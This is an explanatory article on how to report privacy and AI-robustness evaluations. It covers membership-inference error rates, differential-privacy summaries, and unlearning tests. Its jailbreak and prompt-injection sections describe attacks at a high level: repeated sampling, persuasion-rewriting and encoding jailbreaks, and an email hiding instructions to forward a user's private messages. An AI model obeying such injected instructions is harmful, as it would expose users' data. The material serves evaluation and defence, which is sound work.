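Comparing attacks by AUC still gives misleading results. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks have an AUC of about 0.81, but at an FPR of 0.01% one identifies 2.76% of members and the other 0.11%. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) found that a simple threshold attack had a higher AUC than a lower-compute version of LiRA (0.60 against 0.56), although at an FPR of 0.1% it identified 0.1% of members and the LiRA version identified 3.3%.

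### What a point at a low false positive rate leaves out

In their review, Jebreel and colleagues object that even a tiny FPR may be too high if members are rare. On a dataset of shopping records, LiRA had a TPR of 4.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. Its precision, the share of flagged records that are members, is therefore 97.6% if half the candidates are members but 82% if a tenth are. They count an attack as reliable only if its precision reaches 95% when a tenth of the candidates are members, and 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset passed. No attack passed once they also required an accurate, well-trained target model and a practical amount of computing. They conclude that membership inference is a weak threat and that defences that reduce accuracy are hard to justify.

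The arithmetic is right, but it supports publishing error rates, because calculating precision at the review's chosen base rate requires them. The 95% threshold is a judgement about what counts as proof. A list of names that is 82% correct could still be very useful to a blackmailer, and the review also says that less certain guesses can provide leads.

An attacker also has to choose a threshold without knowing which records were in the training data, whereas evaluators usually choose it using the true membership labels. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set the threshold using shadow models, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. Against a CIFAR-10 model trained to avoid overfitting, LiRA's actual false positive rate averaged 0.033%. When 1% of the records were members, on average about a third of those LiRA flagged as members were not.

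A more serious problem is that the TPR is still an average over people. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a "defence" they call name-and-shame. It outputs 1 if one particular person is in the training data and 0 otherwise, so that person has no privacy. But over a dataset of 50,000 records, an attacker's TPR can exceed the FPR by at most one in 50,000. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR can't exceed 0.102%, so the defence looks almost perfect. Adding more well-protected people to the test would make it look even better.

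Ordinary models show a milder form of this. When Aerni and colleagues ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 models, its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was about 4% over all images but 99.9% for the most exposed one. They propose measuring error rates on planted records, known as canaries, that imitate the most exposed data. They retested five published defences using canaries and attacks adapted to each defence, and found about ten times as much leakage as the original evaluations had. None of the five beat well-tuned DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence on every training step and adds Gaussian noise.

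A differential privacy guarantee avoids the averaging problem because it has to hold for every record. But people who publish such guarantees have had other problems with summaries.

### One pair of parameters, two very different limits

Papers that use DP-SGD usually report one pair of ε and δ. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading this can be. Its example is an image classifier that other researchers had trained to 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a published guarantee of ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. According to the paper, a reader who knows only that pair can't rule out an attacker with a TPR of 99.95% at an FPR of 10%. (The formula in the previous section gives 99.97%.) The classifier's full tradeoff curve limits the TPR to 61% at that FPR.

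The gap comes from the pair's straight lines, which here run far below the true curve. At an FPR of about 0.03%, the pair allows for an attacker who catches nearly everyone, but the real limit is about 3% of people. The classifier is much more private than its published guarantee suggests, so a regulator who read the pair literally might reject it needlessly, or demand more noise, which would reduce its accuracy.

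Comparing two values of ε can also mislead when their δ values differ. Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, while Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31. The first mechanism has the larger ε, but its lower μ makes it more private at every FPR. At an FPR of 1%, for example, it limits the TPR to 14.3% instead of 15.5%. Researchers often set δ according to the size of the dataset, so values of ε from different datasets are rarely comparable. Kaissis and colleagues point out that even two mechanisms with the same ε and δ can offer substantially different protection.

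### Regret, or how much a summary loses

Gomez and colleagues propose reporting μ because they consider it impractical to publish the whole curve every time. Software called a privacy accountant first computes the mechanism's tradeoff curve f numerically. The data holder then finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve f_μ lies on or below f at every FPR. That μ is always a valid guarantee, because it may overstate the risk but never understates it. Earlier work estimated μ for DP-SGD with a formula that is exact only for infinitely many training steps, so the estimates could make a mechanism look more private than it was.

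To check how much the summary loses, they use the regret measure that Kaissis and colleagues devised for comparing mechanisms. It has three steps:

1. For a given base rate, find the attacker's lowest average error under the true curve f.
2. Find his lowest average error at the same base rate under the reported curve f_μ. It will be the same or lower.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first, and take the largest difference over all base rates.

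In terms of the curves, regret is the smallest κ for which

f(α + κ) − κ ≤ f_μ(α)

at every α. It is how far one must slide the true curve to the left and down, by the same amount, before no part of it lies above the reported one.

In the randomised survey from the previous section, people answer truthfully with probability 3/4. The Gaussian curve that best fits this survey has μ = 1.35. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 25% chance that Alice's true answer is "yes". If she says "yes", the chance rises only to 50%, so he can do no better than always assuming "no", which is wrong 25% of the time. Under the Gaussian curve, his lowest average error would be 19%. No other base rate gives a larger difference, so the regret is 0.06.

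Gomez and colleagues treat a regret below 0.01 as small enough to ignore. Below that threshold, replacing the true curve with μ changes the attacker's lowest average error by at most one percentage point, at any base rate. They also prove that μ overstates the attacker's greatest advantage, the largest gap between TPR and FPR, by at most two percentage points. That advantage also limits how much the output can help someone guess a person's private attributes or reconstruct their record.

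The limit on the error is absolute, so it is less informative at the low FPRs that Carlini and colleagues had shown to matter. At an FPR of 0.1%, the true TPR may be well under 1%, so an error of one or two percentage points could be larger than the TPR itself. However, the error could only exaggerate the risk, and Gomez and colleagues found that the curves in their examples still agreed closely when plotted on logarithmic axes.

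### Where one number works and where it fails

For the image classifier, the best μ is 1.57, with a regret of about 0.001. The table compares this summary with others, and also gives the same summaries for a single release with Laplace noise of scale 1.

| What the data holder reports | Regret, image classifier | Regret, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | 0.217 | 0.034 |
| Rényi guarantee at every order | 0.208 | 0.034 |
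| μ | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| Full curve | 0 | 0 |

The Rényi guarantee is a curve of numbers, yet for the classifier it loses about 200 times as much as μ does. So how much information a summary contains matters less than whether it suits the mechanism. μ suits DP-SGD because the central limit theorem for privacy applies to DP-SGD's many small noisy steps. Gomez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that regret is below 0.01 whenever DP-SGD runs for at least 400 steps with a noise parameter of at least 2. For a single release with Laplace noise, however, μ is slightly worse than ε.

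The method also works outside machine learning. The US Census Bureau protected the 2020 census with TopDown, a system that adds noise to its population tables. Gomez and colleagues found that μ = 2.702 closely describes TopDown's curve. Their calculation took a few seconds on a laptop, while an earlier analysis of the full curve took more than nine hours on 96 virtual processors. The fit is close, but the privacy guarantee is weak. A reader can calculate from μ alone that, in the worst case, an attacker with an FPR of 1% could reach a TPR of 65%.

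The parameter μ summarises randomised response poorly. For the survey above, μ = 1.35 would imply a TPR of up to 16% at an FPR of 1%, when the true limit is 3%. Gomez and colleagues report a regret of 0.058 for their own example, nearly six times their limit for regret. Here ε is the better summary because it describes the survey's curve exactly.

μ doesn't work for mechanisms that can fail catastrophically. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) discusses a variant of the record-publishing mechanism in the previous section, which outputs a meaningless constant or, sometimes, a random person's record. An attacker can identify some people at an FPR of zero, where every Gaussian curve has a TPR of zero, so no finite μ is a valid guarantee. If the chance of exposure is one in 10,000, the AUC is about 0.50005 and even the full curve looks like blind guessing on ordinary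 axes, but δ directly gives the chance of exposure, 0.0001.

For some other methods, including one common way of privately picking the most popular option from a list, nobody has yet worked out the exact curve in general. For these, Gomez and colleagues advise reporting the tightest guarantee available.

A single number can safely replace a curve if the curve's shape is already known. The designer of DP-SGD chose the noise and can use a privacy accountant to confirm that the curve is close to Gaussian. An evaluator who has only measured an attack doesn't have this information. If she took LiRA's accuracy of 63.8% on CIFAR-10 and assumed a Gaussian curve, she would get μ = 0.71 and predict a TPR of 0.9% at an FPR of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues measured 8.4%. At an FPR of 0.001%, she would predict 0.02%, but they measured 2.2%, over a hundred times as much. Assuming a Gaussian curve means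 treating all the images as equally exposed, but LiRA's success at these rates comes largely from a small group of images that it identifies as training data almost every time.

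## Can jailbreak robustness be reported as a curve?

Each attempt to jailbreak a chatbot either gets the answer the attacker wants or doesn't. A privacy attacker tries to tell two probability distributions apart and can guess wrong, but a jailbreaker makes no such guess, so he has no false positive rate.

An evaluator can instead draw an effort curve, which plots the share of harmful requests the model answers against the attacker's effort, measured in attempts, conversation turns, computing time or money. As with tradeoff curves, one model dominates another if its curve is better at every point. If the curves cross, the choice between the models depends on how much effort attackers will make. But no counterpart to the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the strongest jailbreak at each level of effort, so an effort curve describes only the attack that produced it.

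### Success after K attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and a 90% chance after 230. If the developer cuts p to 0.1%, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance.

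The formula applies to a single request, while a benchmark averages over many requests that may have very different values of p. The table compares three invented models, all with a single-attempt success rate of 1%.

| Attempts per request | Every request works 1% of the time | A tenth of requests work 10% of the time | 1% of requests always work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
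| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 1% |

The first and last models are the two extremes. Over a whole benchmark, the success rate after K attempts is one minus the average of (1 − p)^K, where p is a request's single-attempt success rate. Because (1 − p)^K is convex in p, the success rate after K attempts is highest, for a given average p, when every request has the same p. If a developer publishes only a single-attempt rate of 1%, the rate after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1% to 63%.

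The three models also need different defences. A developer could protect the first by limiting how often each user can try, but this wouldn't protect the last, where the first attempt already works. Its developer would do better to find the few vulnerable requests and fix how the model responds to them.

The single-attempt rate is the right number for some purposes. If a thousand people each make only one request, about ten will succeed against each of the three models. The curve matters when the same attacker can try again.

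An evaluator doesn't need a separate test for each K. If she drew n answers to a request and c of them were harmful, she can estimate the chance of at least one success in K attempts, for any K up to n, as

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

Here C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no harmful answer. She then averages over requests. This only works if she has kept the results for each request, because they can't be recovered from the overall average.

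### Comparisons at unequal effort

Researchers often compare attack success rates measured at different levels of attacker effort. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is usually the share of goals an attacker reaches, rather than the share of attacks that work, and that researchers allow different numbers of attempts per goal.

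Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues, who attacked Llama 2 13B Chat, an openly available model, and reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for a well-known rival. For their own attack, they drew 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model selected the most promising answer, and the attack counted as a success if the judge, the program that decides whether an attack worked, accepted that answer. For the rival, they ran 500 steps of optimisation and then drew a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

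Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Both numbers may be correct, but comparing them doesn't show which attack is better. A fairer test would also give the rival 392 chances, using the intermediate results of its 500 steps. Even then, the two attacks might need very different amounts of computing, so a researcher who cares about that difference would need a different horizontal axis.

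They also repeated part of the original experiment with 100 harmful requests, drawing 49 answers to each request under each sampling setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost all the settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the model's answers more random. The added randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from practically no chance to a small one, and small chances add up over 49 attempts. At p = 3%, for instance, the chance of at least one success is 78%. This is the same effect as in the invented models above, where the spread of p across requests determines the curve.

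Plain repetition was a strong attack on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the model 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of them. An earlier study had reported a rate of 31% for asking once. It had also tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts each. The best method reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. The 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different judges and many of the requests were hardly harmful. Still, a researcher who counts the best of K attempts should show that a new attack beats K plain repetitions, since its apparent success may otherwise come entirely from the retries.

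### Many versions of one attack

An attacker can also change approach between attempts. Most automated attacks have settings, such as the style of persuasion or the length of the conversation, and papers tend to report the result for the best combination. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tests two families of attack on small open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It covers nine combinations of settings for attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request over several rounds, and 36 for attacks that disguise the request in a code.

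They propose two measures to report alongside the best result. Union Coverage is the share of requests for which at least one tested combination succeeded. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best combination is from the average one:

VSM = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

A VSM of 0 means all combinations do equally well, and a value near 1 means the best result is far from typical.

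| Attack family and target model | Best combination | Mean | Union Coverage | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.43 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.84 |

For the encoding attack on Mistral-7B, the best result is about five times the average, so it greatly overstates what a typical version achieves. It also understates what a persistent attacker can do, because each of the 100 requests succeeded with at least one combination. A developer who defended only against the best combination would still be vulnerable to 19 of the requests.

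Maple and colleagues attribute the gap between the best combination and the union to different variants working on different requests. They may be right, but their comparison has the problem Chouldechova and colleagues describe: the best combination gets one run per request, while the union gets nine or 36. In the first round of the rewriting attack on Mistral-7B, three styles of persuasion succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 48%. Three independent attempts with those success rates would succeed at least once on 49%. Repeating the best combination as many times as there were variants would show how much of the gain comes from variety and how much from extra attempts. An attacker benefits from both, so a defender can use Union Coverage without knowing how much each contributes.

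The VSM depends heavily on which combinations the researcher tests. Six of the 36 encoding combinations, with an average success rate of 65.7%, account for most of the successes on Mistral-7B. Over those six alone, the VSM would be 0.19 instead of 0.80 for the same attack and model. A researcher could also raise the VSM by adding combinations that never work. Union Coverage doesn't have this problem, but it can only grow as the researcher tests more combinations, so it gives a minimum for the requests at risk. Readers need the list of tested combinations to interpret either figure.

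### Published curves for prompt injection

Some of the clearest published effort curves are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent will read. For example, the attacker might send an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's private messages. The attacker is a third party, and the user is the victim. The attacker can make many attempts at once by sending the same email to a thousand people. If the attack works 0.1% of the time, it will succeed against one person on average, with a 63% chance of at least one success.

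Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, gives attack success rates for a single attempt and for 200 attempts, over which the attacker can refine its approach. The attacker is Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan. The figures below are for models without additional safeguards and with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

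| Task and model | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Coding, Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Coding, Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% | 70.0% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Computer use, Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 92.9% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in coding, but attacks succeeded in most scenarios in computer use, where the agent operates ordinary programs through their graphical interface, so an average over both tasks would describe neither. In computer use, the comparison with Opus 4.5 also depends on the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 cut the success rate of a single attempt by more than a third, but after 200 attempts the two models were level. The improvement would stop some casual attackers but made no measurable difference against a persistent one.

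Without extended thinking, two of the computer-use curves cross. Sonnet 4.5 has a lower rate than Opus 4.6 after one attempt (19.0% against 20.0%) but a higher rate after 200 (92.9% against 85.7%). The differences are small. All the 200-attempt rates for computer use are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests 14 scenarios. If so, the second gap comes from a single scenario.

The 78.6% is also much lower than the formula predicts from the first column. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed in each scenario. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others. Additional safeguards lowered the rates for Opus 4.6 to 9.7% after one attempt and 57.1% after 200.

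The number of turns in a conversation is also a useful measure of effort. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. An attacker who sees the model's replies can adjust what he says next, so his attempts aren't independent, and his success rate can exceed the maximum that the formula gives for independent attempts.

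OpenAI has since published average attack success rates for its GPT-5.6 models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks hidden in external content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, making Luna the most robust on this measure. The order was reversed in a Gray Swan benchmark discussed in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), where attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The two tests used different attacks and different numbers of attempts. Either could explain the reversal, and readers can't tell which from one average for each model.

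### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results from a later version of the Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark's attacks came from the kind of public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, in which participants tried to hijack AI agents. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models and ran them in 37 scenarios covering coding, other tools and computer use.

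| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate at each point. The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. However, the Claude models ran with their standard filters, and the other models may not have had comparable protection. Fable 5.1's average after 15 attempts combines rates of 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero with other tools. The curve is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

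Here too, the formula overestimates the risk when it starts from the average. It predicts 5.8% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts and 8.6% for Fable 5, somewhat above the measured rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol the gap is much larger. Schneier on Security gives its single-attempt rate in the July version of the benchmark as 3.1%, from which the formula predicts 38% after 15 attempts, nearly twice the measured 20.0%. Anyone who extrapolated from one attempt would have overstated Sol's weakness relative to the other two. (The July figures aren't comparable with the September ones, because Gray Swan had changed the attacks. Opus 5 itself went from 2.0% to 4.8%.)

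Anthropic also tested the models against Shade in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then repeated the test with a stronger version that had trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. These are the results with extended thinking and without the extra safeguard that Anthropic calls prompt injection probes:

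| Coding attacker and measure | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, successful attempts | 9.26% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| First version, scenarios broken | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Stronger version, successful attempts | 56.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Stronger version, scenarios broken | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Fable 5.1, which did better than Opus 5 on the fixed attacks, does worse against the first version of Shade. Attempts succeed 3.5 times as often against Fable 5.1, but the number of broken scenarios differs by only four, which could be chance. The successes against Opus 5 must have been concentrated in some scenarios, because 13 were never broken. If its 2.68% success rate per attempt applied equally to every scenario, 200 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of breaking any given one.

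Against the stronger attacker, the order of the two models reverses again. Opus 5's rate rises from 2.68% to 90.93% with no change to the model. Anthropic considers this a useful stress test but not a realistic threat, because a real attacker usually can't train on the agent's exact task, and repeated attempts are easier to detect. That objection is fair for the absolute rates, but the reversal is still a reason not to rank models by their results against one attacker.

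The adaptive tests also differ from the fixed one in how often another model answers the requests. When Fable 5.1's filter for cyberattacks flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. On the fixed benchmark, 23% of Fable 5.1's runs used the fallback, and attacks succeeded about equally often with and without it. In the first Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests to Fable 5.1, compared with 57% of those to Opus 5. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered for Fable 5.1 and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the overall rate of 9.26% almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8's answers.

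That number is still the relevant one for someone who uses the product, because the fallback is part of the product. But we can learn little from it about Fable 5.1 on its own, because the 369 requests are the ones the filter let through, not a random sample. The attacks in the other 95% might or might not have worked on Fable 5.1 directly. In the stronger test, all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 again came through the fallback, while some successful attacks on Opus 5 worked on the model itself.

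With the probes on, Fable 5.1's rate falls to 2.05% against the first attacker and 12.80% against the stronger one. Opus 5's rates are 0.39% and 18.21%, so which model has the lower rate still depends on the attacker.

Anthropic announced newer models than these on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reviews their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card again has a section on prompt injection.

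### The cost to legitimate users

A chatbot that refuses every request has a perfect effort curve, with no successful attacks at any level of effort, but it is useless. So an evaluator must also measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests. As in the earlier sections, there are two hypotheses, that a request is harmful or that it is legitimate. Refusing a legitimate request is a false positive, and helping with a harmful one is a false negative.

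Anthropic's September system card gives both rates for Claude Code, its programming agent. The test has 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones on security topics, and Anthropic ran each ten times without additional filters. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The table converts the published refusal and success rates into error rates, counting every failure to help with a legitimate request as a false positive.

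| Model | Helped with malicious requests (FNR) | Did not help with legitimate requests (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 9.3% | 3.1% |

Each model has a single operating point here. Mythos 5 is at least as good as Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 on both measures, although its lead over Mythos 5.1 is only a few of the 610 runs in each column. Choosing between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 involves a tradeoff, because Mythos 5 helps with fewer malicious requests (by 7.1 percentage points) but fails on more legitimate ones (by 0.7 points). If one request in a thousand is malicious, Mythos 5 has the lower expected cost only when helping with a malicious request is worse than about 100 wrongful refusals. A buyer who saw only the refusal rates for malicious requests would have no reason to consider Opus 5.

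The test used a fixed set of requests and did not include an attacker who adapts or persists. A fuller evaluation would measure an effort curve and the false positive rate at each of several filter settings.

Anthropic came close to this in its tests of browser agents for the Opus 4.6 system card. An attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. When the model ran without extended thinking, the attacker succeeded in 2.83% of scenarios (11) with no safeguards, 0.26% (one) with the existing safeguards and 0.77% (three) with updated ones. The updated safeguards let slightly more attacks through but produced 15 times fewer false positives in real traffic. Many operators would accept that tradeoff, but to judge it they need the actual false positive rates, because a fifteenfold reduction could mean a fall from 15% to 1% or from 0.15% to 0.01%.

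Announcements often give only one side of the tradeoff. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 in June, then brought it back with a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the filter blocked the jailbreak technique at issue "in over 99% of cases". That is a TPR for one technique, and without an FPR it doesn't show how often the filter blocks legitimate users. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), had said that the original safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and false alarms. If attacks are rare, most of the alarms may be false, and the FPR per session could be close to the overall trigger rate.

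The downside of safeguards can also be measured by lost performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so any difference in their scores comes from the safeguards. The blogger paddo notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that Anthropic attributes the gap to its cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that it chose a wide safety margin and that its filters will continue to block some benign uses.

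Small error rates add up over repeated requests for honest users, just as they do for attackers. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests, each independently. Someone who makes 100 requests in a day has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrongful block. A report that gives attack success after 100 attempts but wrongful blocks per request makes the burden on users look smaller than it is.

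Repeated attempts also limit what a filter can achieve. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success and a filter stops nine in ten of the successful ones at random, the attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 9.5%. After 1,000 attempts, it is back at 63%. The developer could make the filter stricter, which would block more legitimate requests, or suspend accounts after several flagged requests. Suspension limits the number of attempts but locks out the legitimate users whose work the filter flags most often, such as security researchers.

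## What should an unlearning evaluation report?

Unlearning means removing something a trained AI model has learned. Developers use it for two purposes, which need different tests. In data removal, people ask a company to delete their photographs, and the company wants a model that nobody can tell apart from one trained without those photographs. In capability removal, a developer wants a model that can't help with a task such as building a biological weapon, regardless of which documents the knowledge came from.

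An unlearning method can remove the influence of specific training data without removing a capability, and vice versa. A model retrained without one virology paper may know as much virology as before, because many other papers cover the same material. A model that answers every virology question with nonsense has lost the capability, but it is easy to distinguish from a model retrained without the virology data.

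### A hypothesis test for data removal

The surest way to remove data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data. Unlearning methods try to get a similar model with much less computing. Both procedures involve random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so each gives a slightly different model every time. An attacker who receives one model has to decide which procedure produced it. This is the same kind of test as deciding whether Alice's record is in a dataset, with "unlearned" as the positive answer.

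Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, built a contest around this test. By their definition, a method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if its models and retrained ones satisfy the differential privacy inequality in both directions, as the outputs for two neighbouring datasets would. The definition is weaker than differential privacy because it covers only one training set and one set of records to forget. It limits the attacker's error rates in the same way, and solving those limits for ε gives

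ε ≥ max{ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR)}

Any attack therefore gives a lower limit on ε. Take two attacks with δ = 0:

| FPR | FNR | Balanced accuracy | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 72.5% | ln(0.50 / 0.05) = 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 95% | about 52% | ln(0.05 / 0.001) = 3.9 |

Balanced accuracy is the share of models an attacker classifies correctly when half of them are unlearned. The second attack barely beats guessing on this measure because it rarely labels any model as unlearned. But it is stronger evidence of a leak, because it applies that label 50 times as often to unlearned models as to others.

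As with published privacy guarantees, ε alone is less informative than the error rates behind it. An ε of 3.9 would allow a TPR of 98% at an FPR of 5%, but neither attack came close to that.

### The NeurIPS competition

The contest ran from September to November 2023 as part of NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and drew 1,121 teams. The model predicted people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people had asked for their photographs to be deleted. The forget set, the data to remove, was about 2% of the training set. Each team's method had to run in roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes.

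The organisers ran each method 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. Comparing all the weights of so many models would be impractical, so they compared each model's confidence in the correct age group for each forgotten photograph. This gave them 512 confidences per photograph from unlearned models and 512 from retrained ones. They tried many attacks that separate the two groups with one threshold, or with two thresholds when one group is bunched in the middle of the other, and kept the attack that gave the largest ε for that photograph.

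The number of models limits what this procedure can detect. With 512 in each group, the lowest FPR above zero is about 0.2%, so the second attack in the table above could not have appeared. The largest finite estimate of ε is about 6.2, with one error in each group. If an attack made no errors, the organisers set ε to infinity. If only one error rate was zero, they discarded the attack, assuming the zero came from having too few models. That rule could discard an attack that finds half of the unlearned models without a false alarm, even though a slightly looser threshold with one false alarm would still give an ε of about 5.5.

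To rank the teams, the organisers turned each photograph's ε into points, halving the points for every additional 0.5, and averaged them. They then lowered the score of any method whose models were less accurate than retrained ones. Because the points are averaged, a method that leaves every photograph with an ε between 0.5 and 1 scores the same as one that leaves half of them below 0.5 and the other half perfectly identifiable. Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the largest ε instead, but many methods were too similar in the worst case to rank. That is a good reason to average in a contest, but someone whose photograph is among the worst cases would want to know that it is.

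After the contest, Triantafillou and colleagues reran the evaluation with 1,024 models in each group and 20 repetitions. The ranking of the leading entries was stable except under the version of the test that takes the least compute. The contest had used that version, which starts all 512 unlearned models from a single trained model, and the entry with the least randomness scored too low as a result. Several entries beat five existing methods, although the teams had developed them to do well on this score. The entry that forgot best had reset 99% of the model's weights, and it lost the most when the score took accuracy into account.

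The ε values for individual photographs varied widely. Some were close to the maximum under all twelve methods in the comparison, but the hardest photographs to forget were largely different for the two entries that forgot best. Many papers report only the accuracy gap, the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. The evaluation confirmed that this gap is a poor measure of forgetting, since methods with similar gaps had very different forgetting scores.

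The full procedure needs more than 20,000 retrained models, which is impractical for a company that adopted unlearning to avoid retraining even once. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this. A developer could test a method thoroughly once and then rely on the result, but only with good evidence that the method works equally well on new data.

### Random forget sets miss the most exposed records

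Most evaluations test unlearning on randomly chosen records. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that this underestimates leakage, because models memorise some records far more than others. They used membership inference to find the images that a CIFAR-10 classifier had memorised most, then applied each unlearning method to a mixture of these and weakly memorised images. An attacker then tried to tell the forgotten images from images that were never in the training data.

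| Method and images tested | Attack accuracy | TPR at FPR 1% |
|---|---|---|
| GA+, random images | 54.75% | 7% |
| GA+, most memorised images | 68.5% | 22.75% |
| Scrub, random images | 51.75% | 3% |
| Scrub, most memorised images | 68.27% | 8.53% |

GA+ trains the model to do badly on the forgotten images and then repairs the damage, while Scrub pushes the model's answers on those images away from the original model's. For GA+, the formula above gives an ε of at least 1.9 with random images and at least 3.1 with the most memorised ones. These figures are rough because each test used at most a few hundred images, so an FPR of 1% means only a few false positives. The last row also has an accuracy gap of 7.5 points, almost the same as the 7.75 points for GA+, although GA+ leaks nearly three times as much as measured by TPR.

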